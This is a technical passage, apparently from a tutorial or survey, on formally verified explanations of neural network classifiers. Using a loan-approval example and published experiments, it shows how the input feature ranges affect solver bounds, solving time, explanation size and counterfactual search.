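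The area is only a rough guide to solving time, and it depends on the units of measurement. Writing income in single units instead of thousands would multiply the area by a million without changing the problem. The area is useful for comparing different bounds on the same hidden unit.

Zelazny, Wu and colleagues explain in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* that, for one unit with given bounds, the triangle is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU graph. Any further improvement must come from better bounds or from constraints that account for how z depends on other variables.

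The triangle also provides a method of calculating bounds that lies between interval propagation and MILP. In the example of Gomes and colleagues, the pre-activation of q ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so the top side of its triangle is q ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.25. Since p = x1 + x2 throughout the domain, it follows that

o1 ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.25 ≤ 1.05 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.55.

This is better than 1.7 because x2 now has one value in the whole expression, but it is still above the true maximum of 1.4. The same calculation for every bound gives:

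| Method | Bounds on o1 | Bounds on o2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.2 to 1.7 | −0.3 to 1.2 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.2 to 1.55 | 0.05 to 1.0 |
| MILP | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

Tjeng and colleagues first calculate a unit's bounds by interval propagation, which is fast, and use the slower linear relaxation only if the unit is still undecided. For the second loan unit over the dataset ranges, they would stop at the upper bound of −5 because it already shows that the unit is off. On one digit classifier, this approach cut the average time for calculating bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per image.

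### What tighter bounds save

Fischetti and Jo tested their MILP bounds on five networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 24 to 70 hidden units. For each image, the solver had to find the smallest total change in pixel brightness that would make the network read the digit as a particular wrong one, such as a 0 as a 5. In the basic version, the solver worked out its own bounds from the pixel ranges. In the improved version, it received the MILP bounds. Each figure is based on 100 runs with a limit of 300 seconds per run:

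| Hidden units | Solved, basic | Solved, improved | Average time, basic | Average time, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 54 | 24% | 98% | 263 s | 44 s |
| 70 | 7% | 67% | 291 s | 171 s |

Unsolved runs count as 300 seconds, so the averages understate how long the harder problems would have taken. The times also leave out calculating the MILP bounds, for which Fischetti and Jo allowed up to five minutes per bound. They calculated these bounds once per network and stored them for reuse. An analyst can keep using stored bounds after narrowing a feature range, but has to recalculate them after widening one.

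Both versions used the same pixel ranges, so the whole gain came from better calculation. Tighter bounds don't always save time overall. Zelazny and colleagues used small MILP problems to tighten the bounds on four larger digit networks and solved 2,378 verification problems, while the competing method PRIMA solved 2,183. But the times they list for their method add up to about two and a half times PRIMA's total.

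Tjeng and colleagues tested how the input domain used to calculate bounds on hidden units affects solving time. They used a solver to check whether changing each pixel of an image by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change a network's classification. Normally they calculated the bounds from this small neighbourhood of the image. For comparison, they calculated them from the full pixel ranges and restricted the input to the neighbourhood only afterwards, so the solver was given the same question. The average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds per image, excluding a one-time calculation of the full-range bounds that took about an hour.

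The loan network shows why a neighbourhood helps so much. Suppose each feature of the applicant aged 40 with an income of 60 may change by at most 10, so that age runs from 30 to 50 and income from 50 to 70. The first pre-activation is then between 25 and 55, and the second between −65 and −45. Both units are stable, the score is between 15 and 45, and interval propagation alone proves that everyone in this neighbourhood is approved.

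In Tjeng and colleagues' digit network, an average of 121 of the 4,804 hidden units remained undecided within a neighbourhood, and each image took an average of 3.5 seconds. A second network with the same layout but different training had 546 undecided units and took an average of 136 seconds per image. The number of undecided units seems to affect this time far more than the size of the network does. Both networks were trained to resist small changes, which Tjeng and colleagues believe also makes units stable near each image. Ordinary networks may therefore gain less.

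In a test by Tjeng and colleagues, replacing the separate bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, also raised the average total time from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds per image. They attribute this simplification to three earlier programs. For the first loan unit over the dataset ranges, it would lower l from −35 to −91.5 and increase the triangle's area from 1,601 to 4,186.

### Fixing features

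A sufficient explanation over dataset ranges has to hold across the whole box those ranges define, not just in a small neighbourhood of the input. But most queries in the deletion algorithm still have some features fixed, so they cover only the part of the box where those features keep their fixed values.

Fixing the loan applicant's age at 40, for example, gives the second unit a pre-activation of exactly −55, so the unit is stable whether the maximum age is 90 or 120. Income can still vary, so the first unit's pre-activation runs from −10 to 80 over the dataset range and from −20 to 480 over the wide one. The corresponding triangles have areas of 400 and 4,800, about a quarter and a third of their earlier sizes.

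Gomes and colleagues use this by repeating interval propagation for every query. If the lower bound on the predicted class's output exceeds the upper bounds on all the others, the feature can stay free and no solver is needed. In their two-feature example, the input (0.7, 0.2) produces outputs o1 = 1.4 and o2 = 0.4. With x1 fixed and x2 free, o1 lies between 1.1 and 1.7 and o2 between 0.4 and 1.0. The intervals don't overlap, so x2 is unnecessary. Bassan and colleagues give a similar example with three features, where one output lies between 46 and 55 and the other between 15 and 22.

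If x1 is free instead and x2 is fixed, the intervals are 0.2 to 1.4 and −0.3 to 0.9. (Gomes and colleagues print upper bounds of 1.0 and 0.5, but the first must be a slip, since the original input already has an output of 1.4.) The intervals overlap, so the program calls the solver. It passes the solver the tighter of the old and new bounds for each unit and removes the on/off variables of units that have become stable. It then restores the original bounds before moving to the next feature.

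Gomes and colleagues compared this method with the original procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues on 14 networks. Both produce the same explanations. These six networks show the spread of the results, with total times for all the explained rows. The last two columns show the share of on/off variables that the software could remove, first over the full feature ranges and then after fixing features:

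| Dataset and network | Original time | New time | Removable, full ranges | Removable, features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 6 layers of 8 units | 4.8 s | 5.7 s | 23% | 67% |
| Sonar, 8 layers of 12 | 161 s | 59 s | 8% | 48% |
| Digits, 3 layers of 8 | 187 s | 189 s | 0% | 52% |
| Digits, 6 layers of 12 | 3,505 s | 376 s | 6% | 67% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 8 | 1,456 s | 2,444 s | 0% | 61% |
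| MNIST, 6 layers of 8 | 9,171 s | 2,513 s | 0% | 59% |

The largest time saving was about 89%, on the deepest Digits network. The new method was slower on eight of the 14 networks, most of them small ones whose original queries were already easy. It also took 68% longer on an MNIST network with 784 input features, where repeating the interval calculation for each feature adds time.

This overhead does not appear to be minimal in the measurements by Gomes and colleagues, but they describe it that way. For that MNIST network, they report 0.13 seconds in the solver out of a total of 2,444 seconds, so nearly all the time went into other steps. The reported solver times are also almost the same for all four Digits networks, between 0.56 and 0.58 seconds, although harder networks should produce harder queries. The total times are therefore safer to compare.

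Over the full ranges, between 0% and 23% of the on/off variables could be removed across the 14 networks. After fixing features, the share rose for every network, to between 32% and 68%. Gomes and colleagues write that it was always more than half, but this is not true of three networks in their table. These percentages cover only the queries that interval propagation had failed to settle, so they leave out the easiest ones.

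### Splitting ranges

Queiroz and colleagues narrow the ranges of free features by cutting them in half, which they call domain slicing. A prediction is guaranteed over the whole range if and only if it is guaranteed over both halves, so slicing doesn't change the explanation. If one half contains a counterexample, there is no need to search the other.

For example, if we cut the wide age range at 60, the loan network's second unit becomes stable for ages 0 to 60, where its pre-activation lies between −95 and −35. For ages 60 to 120, the pre-activation lies between −35 and 25, so the unit remains undecided. The solver now has two problems, one of them easier than the original. Each additional sliced feature doubles the number of problems, so Queiroz and colleagues sliced at most three features, which they chose at random.

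They tested 15 networks, with two to four hidden layers of 16 units, on five datasets. Over the full ranges, only 0% to 3% of the on/off variables could be removed. Loose bounds are unlikely to be the reason, because the encoding computes its bounds by optimisation rather than interval propagation. Most units in these networks can be on for some inputs in the box and off for others. The second loan unit is unusual in this respect, because its threshold of 95 is just above the oldest applicant's age in the records.

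With three sliced features, the removable share rose to 23% for a four-layer network on the Australian credit data, and total explanation time fell by 37%, to 3,867 seconds. The largest reduction in time was 40%, for a four-layer network on heart-disease data. But that network's removable share rose only from 3% to just under 5%, so most of the reduction must have had another cause, perhaps the smaller triangles of the units that remained undecided.

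Other networks became slower. On hepatitis data, three slices more than doubled the time for a two-layer network, from 4.5 to 10 seconds, and added 35% for a four-layer one. On a three-layer network for car data, one slice reduced the time by 13%, two increased it by 22% and three reduced it by 9%, although no variables could be removed at any stage. Queiroz and colleagues picked features at random and report only one total for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

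Mohammadi and colleagues use small domains to search for the nearest input with a different prediction. They start with a very small distance from the original input and calculate new bounds for that distance. One version of their method then removes the stable units from the problem. If the solver finds no input with a different prediction, they double the distance and try again, so the domain becomes large only if the nearest such input is far away.

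Full feature ranges are thus needed to write down the constants l and u, but they make few units stable. Most of the simplification in these experiments came from fixing features, splitting their ranges or staying close to one input. None of the experiments compared a dataset range with a somewhat wider one on the same network, so they don't measure how much time more cautious limits would add. For the loan network, raising the maximum age from 90 to 120 adds one on/off variable, or none in queries that fix the applicant's age at 40.

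## How the chosen ranges change an explanation

Raising the loan network's maximum age from 90 to 120 also changes the explanation for the approved applicant aged 40 with an income of 60.

Over the dataset ranges, the explanation is income alone. With income fixed at 60 and age free, the score is 50 − 0.5a, which is still 5 at age 90. With age fixed at 40 and income free, the score can fall to −10, so the explanation must include income.

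Over the wide ranges, an income of 60 no longer guarantees approval by itself, so the explanation consists of both age and income. With an income of 60, the score is 2.5 at age 95. At age 96, the second hidden unit is on and the score is 60 − 48 − 2 − 10 = 0, so the network rejects the application.

### Smaller domains and shorter explanations

Let D be an input domain and D′ a smaller domain inside it that still contains the input v. Suppose a set S of features is sufficient over D, meaning that every x in D that agrees with v on S has the prediction c. Every x in D′ is also in D, so S is sufficient over D′ too. Some features in S may no longer be needed, and removing these one at a time leaves an explanation over D′. Every explanation over D therefore contains an explanation over D′, so the smallest explanation cannot grow when the ranges shrink.

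Marques-Silva points out that a sufficient set also stays sufficient when it gains features. This holds for the same reason: fixing another feature, like narrowing a range, leaves fewer inputs that could break the guarantee. The proof also applies to domains that exclude impossible combinations of values, because such a domain is part of a box. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) covers these domains.

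The rule is reversed for contrastive explanations. Narrowing the ranges can make a contrastive explanation disappear by removing inputs with a different prediction, while widening them keeps all such inputs.

These are all the explanations for the 40-year-old applicant over four domains, each inside the one above it:

| Age | Income | Sufficient explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
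| 0 to 120 | 0 to 500 | {age, income} | {age} and {income} |
| 17 to 90 | 10 to 100 | {income} | {income} |
| 17 to 90 | 50 to 100 | {age} and {income} | {age, income} |
| 17 to 90 | 60 to 100 | the empty set | none |

With a minimum income of 50, the applicant's age becomes a sufficient explanation, although it was not part of the explanation over the dataset ranges. Everyone aged 40 in that domain is approved, because at that age the network rejects only incomes of 30 or less. A rejection now requires changing both features, for example to an age of 90 and an income of 50.

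With a minimum income of 60, the lowest possible score is 60 − 45 − 10 = 5. The network therefore approves everyone in the domain, and no feature needs to stay fixed. The empty explanation is correct, but it gives the applicant no information. A lender whose records happened to include only incomes of 60 or more would get this empty explanation for every customer.

The bounds also affect what a refused applicant can learn. Someone aged 40 with an income of 20 has a score of −10. Over the dataset ranges, {age} is a contrastive explanation, since a 17-year-old with the same income would score 1.5. If the youngest person in the records had been 20, lowering the age to that bound would only raise the score to 0, and {age} would not be a contrastive explanation.

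A shorter explanation over a smaller domain depends on an extra condition, so it is not necessarily a stronger result. An income of 60 does not guarantee approval over the wide ranges, but it does if the age is from 17 to 90. Someone who receives only the feature list {income} cannot see the age condition. A solver can find how far the age range can extend before the explanation fails by minimising the age subject to an income of 60, an age of at least 40 and a score of at most 0. The minimum is 96, so any maximum age below 96 gives the same explanation.

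One argument for the narrower ranges is that a network may behave unpredictably on inputs far outside the range of its training data, which is why Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues assume finite ranges in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*. Also, if nobody over 90 will ever apply, the network's output for a 96-year-old is irrelevant to explaining its decision about a 40-year-old. These are reasons for some finite limit, but not for setting it at the age of the oldest person in the records.

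### A longer explanation over a smaller domain

The rule about size applies only to the smallest explanation, which the deletion algorithm may not find, so the explanation it returns can get longer when the domain shrinks.

For example, a classifier with three features might predict 1 if x1 = 1, or if x1 = 0 and x2 = x3 = 1, and predict 0 otherwise. Both x2 and x3 can be 0 or 1. The input is (1, 1, 1), for which the classifier predicts 1, and the algorithm frees the features in the order x1, x2, x3.

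If x1 can be 0 or 1, the algorithm frees it, because (0, 1, 1) also has the prediction 1. It then has to keep x2, because (0, 0, 1) has the prediction 0, and x3, because (0, 1, 0) also has the prediction 0. The explanation is {x2, x3}.

Now let x1 also take the value 2. Freeing x1 would allow (2, 1, 1), whose prediction is 0, so x1 stays fixed at 1. Fixing x1 at 1 is enough to guarantee the prediction, so the algorithm frees the other two features. The larger domain therefore gives the shorter explanation {x1}.

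{x1} is also an explanation over the smaller domain, as the proof implies, but the algorithm does not return {x1} because it has already freed x1. So if an analyst runs the algorithm once per input for each of two sets of ranges and compares the average explanation lengths, some of the difference may come from the order of the features.

An analyst who already has an explanation over the larger domain can avoid the problem by starting the algorithm from that explanation instead of from the full set of features. The explanation is still sufficient over the smaller domain, so the algorithm can only keep it or shorten it. An explanation over the dataset ranges may not be sufficient over wider ones, so the analyst can't rely on it as a starting point for them.

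### The price of freeing a feature

For a linear model, it is possible to calculate exactly how much each bound matters. Suppose the score is

s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

and the model approves an applicant v whose score s(v) is positive. Call this score the margin. Freeing feature i lets it move to whichever end of its range lowers the score. If wᵢ is positive, that is the lower bound lᵢ, and the score falls by wᵢ(vᵢ − lᵢ). If wᵢ is negative, it is the upper bound uᵢ, and the score falls by |wᵢ|(uᵢ − vᵢ). In both cases,

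price of feature i = |wᵢ| × distance from vᵢ to the unfavourable bound.

The features of a linear model act independently, so the largest reductions in the margin that each can cause add up. A set of features can all vary freely within their ranges without changing the prediction if and only if these reductions total less than the margin.

Suppose the margin is 1.8, the weight for age is −0.04 per year and the applicant is 40. The price of age is 0.04 × (u − 40), where u is the maximum age. This is less than 1.8 only if u is below 85:

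| Maximum age | Price of freeing age | Can age be free? |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 85 | 1.8 | No |
| 90 | 2.0 | No |
| 120 | 3.2 | No |
| 400 | 14.4 | No |

The minimum age makes no difference because a lower age only raises the score. For a refused applicant, the minimum would matter instead of the maximum.

To find the smallest explanation of a linear model's prediction, an analyst can free features in order of how much each could reduce the margin, starting with the smallest reduction and stopping before the combined reduction would exceed the margin. This frees as many features as possible.

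The last row of the table is the clerk's typing error, an age of 400 instead of 40. Suppose the oldest genuine applicant is 80. The error raises the largest drop in score that changing age can cause from 1.6 to 14.4 for this applicant, and to at least 12.8 for everyone up to the age of 80. Age then has to stay in the explanation of every approval with a margin of 12.8 or less, so the error changes explanations for people whose own records are correct.

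The error can also remove a different feature from the explanation. Suppose freeing the applicant's years of employment uses 0.5 of the available 1.8. With the correct range, an algorithm that starts with age uses 1.6 to free it, which leaves only 0.2, so it has to keep employment fixed. With the wrong range, it keeps age fixed, still has the full 1.8, and frees employment. The explanation then contains age instead of employment, although the model hasn't changed.

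Min-max scaling moves this effect into the weights. A scaled feature has a range of width 1, so its weight is the original weight times the width of the original range. For ages 17 to 80, the scaled weight is −0.04 × 63 = −2.52. For ages 17 to 400, it is −15.32. The two models make the same predictions, but someone comparing the scaled weights could conclude that age matters six times as much in the second model.

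A neural network has no single weight per feature, because the slope changes whenever a hidden unit switches on or off. The same reasoning works for the loan network if the drop in score from freeing a feature is calculated through the whole network. Over the dataset ranges, freeing age can lower the score by up to 0.5 × 50 = 25, which is within the applicant's margin of 30. Over the wide ranges, it can lower the score by up to 90, with 40 coming from the first hidden unit and 50 from the second. If the age range ran to 400 and incomes still ended at 100, freeing age would allow a score of −620 whatever the income, so age would be in every explanation of every approval.

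### Explanations with intervals

An explanation that fixes income at exactly 60 doesn't apply to someone who earns 61. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces each fixed value with a set of values. The method starts with a sufficient explanation and enlarges each feature's set as far as possible while still guaranteeing the same prediction for every input in the domain whose values fall within the sets. For a numerical feature, the set is usually a single interval.

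Expanding the features' sets of values is closely related to freeing features. Izza and colleagues point out that the procedure can also start with all the features. Any feature whose set grows to its whole range then drops out, and the remaining features form an ordinary sufficient explanation. Whether a set grows that far depends on the range as well as on the network.

For the loan applicant, whose income is 60, the explanation {income} over the dataset ranges expands to "income above 55". Letting age vary uses 25 of the margin of 30, so the income can fall by less than 5. Each extra year of maximum age raises this threshold by 0.5 up to the age of 95, and by 2.5 after that. Over the wide ranges, income alone guarantees approval only when it is above 120. Nobody in the lender's records earns that much, and the rule no longer covers this applicant.

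That applicant's explanation over the wide ranges needs an interval for each feature, and the result depends on which feature expands first. Rocha Filho and colleagues find each end of an interval by solving an optimisation problem like the one that gave the age of 96. They call this method Onestep, because Izza and colleagues' procedure moves each end outwards in small steps. A second method, Twostep, first grants each feature only part of its possible expansion and then expands all of them again. With half of the expansion granted in the first round, the three possibilities for the applicant are:

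| Method | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Onestep, age first | 0 to just below 96 | 60 to 500 |
| Onestep, income first | 0 to 40 | just above 30 to 500 |
| Twostep, age first | 0 to just below 84 | 52 to 500 |

All three are correct. With Onestep, the feature that expands first uses up the whole margin, and the other can't move in the unfavourable direction from the applicant's value.

### Interval ends that come from the domain

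In all three explanations, the minimum age is 0 and the maximum income is 500. These values come from the input bounds and do not describe the network, which would also approve an income of 600. When Rocha Filho and colleagues' optimisation finds no change in the prediction between the input's value and a bound, their method sets that end of the interval to the bound.

In a linear model, moving a feature in the direction that raises the score can't turn an approval into a refusal, so the feature's interval extends to the edge of the domain on that side. At least one end of every interval is therefore a bound that the analyst supplied.

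Rocha Filho and colleagues print several examples. For an iris flower that a linear model classified as the species *setosa*, Onestep gives these conditions:

| Feature (cm) | Value in this flower | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal width | 3.4 | 2.51 to 4.40 |
| Petal length | 1.4 | 1.00 to 1.40 |
| Petal width | 0.3 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Three of the six endpoints are dataset extremes: the widest sepal (4.40 cm), the shortest petal (1.00 cm) and the narrowest petal (0.10 cm). Two others are the flower's own measurements. Only the 2.51 comes from the model, and sepal width was the first feature to expand.

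An explanation for a diabetes patient has a more misleading bound. It guarantees a positive prediction for glucose from 188.96 to 199 and a body mass index from 35.66 to 67.10. The glucose range stops at 199 only because that is the largest value in the dataset, but a doctor might wonder why the rule excludes 205, which would point even more strongly to diabetes. Doctors commonly diagnose diabetes when a two-hour glucose level reaches 200, which may be why a dataset for predicting later diabetes has no higher values.

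For one wine, Onestep's interval for flavanoids contains only the wine's own value, 0.34. The interval couldn't extend downwards because 0.34 is the minimum in the dataset, and it couldn't extend upwards because Onestep had already expanded another feature, total phenols, from 0.98 to 1.95. Twostep stops total phenols at 1.57 and gets an interval of 0.34 to 0.48 for flavanoids.

An interval end can also be neither the network's boundary nor the edge of the domain. Kolárik and colleagues use a small network with three features that each range from 0 to 4:

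h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x3)

h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)

The network predicts class 1 if h1 is at least 4·h2. For the input (1, 1, 3), Kolárik and colleagues give the interval explanation 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4. Raising x1 or x3 increases h1 and never increases h2, so the upper ends of 4 come only from the domain. The lower end for x1 is the input's value, although with x3 at 3 or more, x1 could go down to 1/6 before the prediction changed. Their definition allows this narrower interval because, unlike that of Izza and colleagues, it doesn't require the intervals to be as large as possible.

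The maximum of x2 is the bound that matters most in this example, even though x2 isn't in the explanation. If that maximum were above 5.25 instead of 4, the explanation would be false. For example, the input (1, 5.5, 3) gives h1 = 5 and h2 = 1.5, and the network predicts class 2 because 5 is less than 6.

A reader can tell these cases apart only if the explanation marks which endpoints of an interval come from the domain. For example, "income above 55, checked up to 100" would be more informative than "income from 55 to 100".

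### Conditions on several features at once

Intervals treat every feature separately, but many decisions depend on how features relate to each other. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, allow any logical formula over the features that guarantees the prediction. Over the dataset ranges, one formula describes all the loan network's approvals:

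m − 0.5a > 10.

In this region, the income exceeds half the age by more than 10. No set of intervals can describe the region exactly because its edge is a sloping line.

Whether the formula is correct also depends on the domain. A 96-year-old with an income of 60 satisfies it, since 60 − 48 = 12, but the network rejects this applicant. Over the wide ranges, the formula needs the additional condition m − 2.5a > −180, which accounts for the second hidden unit.

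Labbaf and colleagues obtain their formulas by Craig interpolation, which starts with two sets of constraints that contradict each other. The first contains the input's values, and the second contains the network, the feature ranges and the condition that the prediction is different. From the solver's proof of the contradiction, the method extracts a formula that follows from the first set and still contradicts the second. Every input within the feature ranges that satisfies this formula must have the original prediction. The proof can use those ranges, so an input outside them may satisfy the formula and have a different prediction.

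They compared three kinds of explanation for a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features, using 303 patients. "Relaxed" features are those that an explanation doesn't tie to the patient's exact value:

| Explanation | Features relaxed | Conditions in the formula | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
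| Craig interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

The formulas from interpolation give every feature some freedom, but a doctor would have to read about 51 inequalities. When Labbaf and colleagues compared these formulas with interval explanations in pairs, each consistently covered some inputs that the other missed. The 79% figure may understate what intervals can do, because Labbaf and colleagues strictly limited the number of attempts to extend each one.

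### Measuring how much an explanation covers

One way to judge an interval explanation is to count the rows of the dataset that satisfy it. Rocha Filho and colleagues did this for a linear model and a small neural network on each of their 12 datasets. They describe the measure as a proportion, but the values are clearly average numbers of rows, because many are above 1. The row being explained always counts, so the minimum is 1. These are the results for Onestep on eight of the datasets:

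| Dataset | Features | Rows | Rows covered, linear model | Rows covered, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 4 | 748 | 519.92 | 149.55 |
| Banknote | 4 | 1,372 | 36.03 | 25.15 |
| Pima | 8 | 768 | 12.07 | 7.42 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Climate | 18 | 540 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Parkinsons | 22 | 195 | 2.20 | 1.03 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 569 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

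For the network on the last five datasets, an explanation hardly ever applied to any row except the one it was made for. The intervals were meant to make explanations more general, but they did not do so here. Twostep changed the average number of rows an explanation applied to by at most 0.01 on each of these datasets. Its largest improvement, 72.6% on a dataset of glass samples, raised the average from 1.46 rows to 2.52.

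The feature ranges are only partly responsible for the low coverage. On the Blood Transfusion data, with the same ranges, explanations of the linear model covered more than three times as many rows as explanations of the network. A row must satisfy every interval to be covered, so a single interval as narrow as 0.34 to 0.34 excludes almost all rows. Rocha Filho and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the number of features, and coverage does fall sharply between the datasets with 4 features and those with 13 or more. They also note that starting from a different explanation with fewer features might give higher coverage.

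Wide ranges probably contribute. Each free feature uses up part of the margin, as age does in the loan network, and widening its range leaves less for the other features' intervals. But Rocha Filho and colleagues never varied the ranges, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

Another measure is the share of the input domain that an explanation occupies. In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues estimate this share by sampling random points throughout the domain and counting those that satisfy the explanation. On the heart-attack data, the average share ranged from 0.0000077 to 0.0035, depending on the variant of Craig interpolation. Estimating such small shares accurately requires many points. For a variant with an average share of 0.00034, the error was 15% with 100,000 points and 1% with ten million, which took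 97 seconds.

The feature ranges affect this share through both the size of the explanation and the size of the domain it is divided by. In the loan network, "income above 55" occupies half of the box over the dataset ranges, since 45 of the 90 units of income satisfy it. Over the wide ranges, "income above 120" occupies 76% of the box. By this measure, the stricter rule is more general, although it covers none of the applicants in the records. Leopardi and colleagues propose the measure for comparing explanations of the same network, which only makes sense if the explanations share a domain.

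### Explanations within a distance of the input

Many researchers avoid using dataset ranges by considering only inputs within a distance ε of the original input. By the proof above, if this neighbourhood lies inside the full feature ranges, the smallest explanation within it is no larger than the smallest one over the full ranges. A small explanation over the neighbourhood is therefore no evidence that the method that produced it is better than one that covers the full ranges.

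Suppose both features of the 40-year-old applicant can change by up to ε, in years for age and in thousands for income:

| ε | Sufficient explanations |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | the empty set |
| 20 to just below 30 | {age} and {income} |
| 30 to just below 56 | {income} |
| 56 or more | {age, income} |

These are the same four results as for the four domains earlier. Choosing ε replaces choosing the ranges and affects the explanation just as much. The value of ε is also harder for a lender to justify, because an age limit can be based on who may apply for a loan, but nothing about lending makes 20 a more natural distance than 30.

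A single ε for all features also needs a common unit, so analysts usually scale the features first. With min-max scaling, the dataset ranges determine the size of the neighbourhood. For the loan data, an ε of 0.2 corresponds to 14.6 years and 18,000 in income, and the applicant's explanation is empty. After the typing error, the same ε corresponds to 76.6 years, so the neighbourhood includes people aged 116. The network rejects them at an income of 60, so the explanation becomes {age}.

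The neighbourhood may also extend beyond the dataset ranges. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, explain a breast-cancer network's prediction with nine features and an ε of 0.6. The first feature's value is 1.0, the top of its scale. Their definition doesn't cap the neighbourhood there, so as written it allows values up to 1.6.

Their example also shows how the solver's time limit can affect an explanation. The standard procedure tries to free the features in order. It frees features 1 to 5 but keeps feature 6 fixed because the solver finds a counterexample. The solver runs out of time on feature 7, so the procedure keeps it fixed as a precaution. The procedure then frees feature 8, keeps feature 9 fixed after another timeout and returns {6, 7, 9}, although feature 7 or 9 might be unnecessary.

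De Palma and colleagues instead label feature 7 "unknown" and let it vary while they test the remaining features. This enlarges the set of inputs in each later query, and the solver now finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The explanation then contains features 6, 7, 8 and 9, with 7 ranked as less important than the three features that have counterexamples. Feature 8 is new to the explanation, although the network, the input and ε are the same.

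Wider feature ranges can also lengthen an explanation by causing queries to time out. They tend to leave more hidden units undecided, which makes queries harder, and a procedure that keeps a feature whenever its query times out may keep features that have no counterexample. On a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units, De Palma and colleagues' standard procedure kept a large part of the image fixed, mostly because of unresolved queries. If an analyst reports which features were kept because of a counterexample and which because of a timeout, readers can see how much of the explanation's length is due to the network and how much to the solver.

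## Inputs and counterfactuals outside the ranges

A real applicant can be older than the oldest person in the lender's records. The solver's constraints then exclude the input being explained, and the solver can return a false result without an error message. It can also miss a change that would get a refused applicant approved, if that change falls outside the ranges. The loan-network examples here are calculations, not reported incidents.

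### Applicants outside the ranges

For an applicant aged 93 with an income of 60, the first pre-activation is 60 − 46.5 = 13.5 and the score is 3.5, so the network approves the loan. To explain the approval, the deletion algorithm starts with the line a = 93. But the constraints also include 17 ≤ a ≤ 90, so no numbers can satisfy all of them.

If the constraints have no solution, the algorithm concludes that the prediction can't change. But contradictory constraints have no solution whatever the network does, so they entail every statement, including both "the network approves" and "the network rejects". An explanation is vacuous if it passes the test only because the constraints contradict each other.

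Whether the applicant gets a vacuous explanation depends on the order in which the algorithm tests the features:

| Order | First query | Second query | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | Age fixed at 93: contradiction, so income stays free | Nothing fixed: counterexample, so age stays fixed | {age = 93} |
| Age first | Income fixed at 60: no counterexample, so age stays free | Nothing fixed: counterexample, so income stays fixed | {income = 60} |

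The explanation {age = 93} is wrong because it means that the network approves every 93-year-old, and the network approves only those with incomes above 56.5. A 93-year-old with an income of 10, for example, gets a score of −10. The explanation {income = 60} is correct for ages 17 to 90. It also holds at 93, but the solver hasn't proved that.

Suppose a network has 20 features and only the applicant's age is out of range. As long as age is fixed, every query is contradictory, so the algorithm frees each feature it tests. It gets its first meaningful answer when it tries freeing age. If there is a counterexample, it fixes age again, the contradiction returns, and it frees all the remaining features too. The explanation then contains only age, and a reader would normally take such a short explanation as a sign of a very simple decision.

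Contrastive explanations don't reveal the mistake. No input in the domain has an age of 93, so every counterexample must change the age, and the only contrastive explanation is {age, income}. This is consistent with the sufficient explanations {age} and {income}, as the theorem by Ignatiev and colleagues requires. In reality, lowering the income to 56 is enough alone for a rejection.

Gomes and colleagues require by definition that every value of the explained input lie within its feature's range. The algorithm in their paper does not check this, so whoever supplies the input must.

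### Outdated bounds on hidden units

An analyst who notices the contradiction might delete the age limits and try again, but the constraints would still contain the hidden-unit bounds that the software calculated from those limits. Gomes and colleagues, for instance, calculate tight bounds immediately after training and reuse them for later explanations.

Over the dataset ranges, the second loan unit is always off, so the encoding contains the line h2 = 0. This is wrong for an applicant aged 97 with an income of 60:

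| | Network | Encoding with the old bounds |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| h2 | 2 | 0 |
| Score | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The solver is now proving facts about a different network. This can also affect applicants who were always inside the ranges. Suppose the lender raises the maximum age to 99 but keeps the old bounds. For the applicant aged 40 with an income of 60, fixing income gives an encoded score of at least 60 − 49.5 − 10 = 0.5, so the explanation is still {income}. But the actual network rejects people aged 96 to 99 with that income.

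Undecided units cause a different problem, because their old bounds are constants in the inequalities. At age 40 and an income of 150, the first pre-activation is 130, and the old upper bound is 91.5. Even though the analyst has removed the input ranges, the encoding still requires h1 ≥ 130 and h1 ≤ 91.5·d1, which is again a contradiction because d1 is at most 1.

The bounds that Gomes and colleagues recalculate for each query can help detect inputs outside the domain with little computation. For the 93-year-old, the second pre-activation is exactly −2, but the old upper bound is −5. Keeping the tighter value at each end puts the lower bound (−2) above the upper bound (−5), which can't happen for an input inside the domain.

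### When a search finds no counterfactual

A counterfactual is a changed input that gets the other decision. Unlike a contrastive explanation, it gives the features' new values. Researchers who study *recourse* ask whether people can get a different decision by changing things they control, such as their savings but not their age.

Suppose the largest income in the lender's records is 50 instead of 100. An applicant aged 88 with an income of 45 has a score of 45 − 44 − 10 = −9. Getting older only lowers the score, so only a higher income could help. At the maximum of 50 the score is still −4, so the search finds no counterfactual, even though the network would approve the applicant at any income above 54.

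At age 80, an income of 50 gives a score of exactly 0, so everyone aged 80 to 90 would get the same answer. The lender would tell them that nothing can help, only because no past customer earned more than 50.

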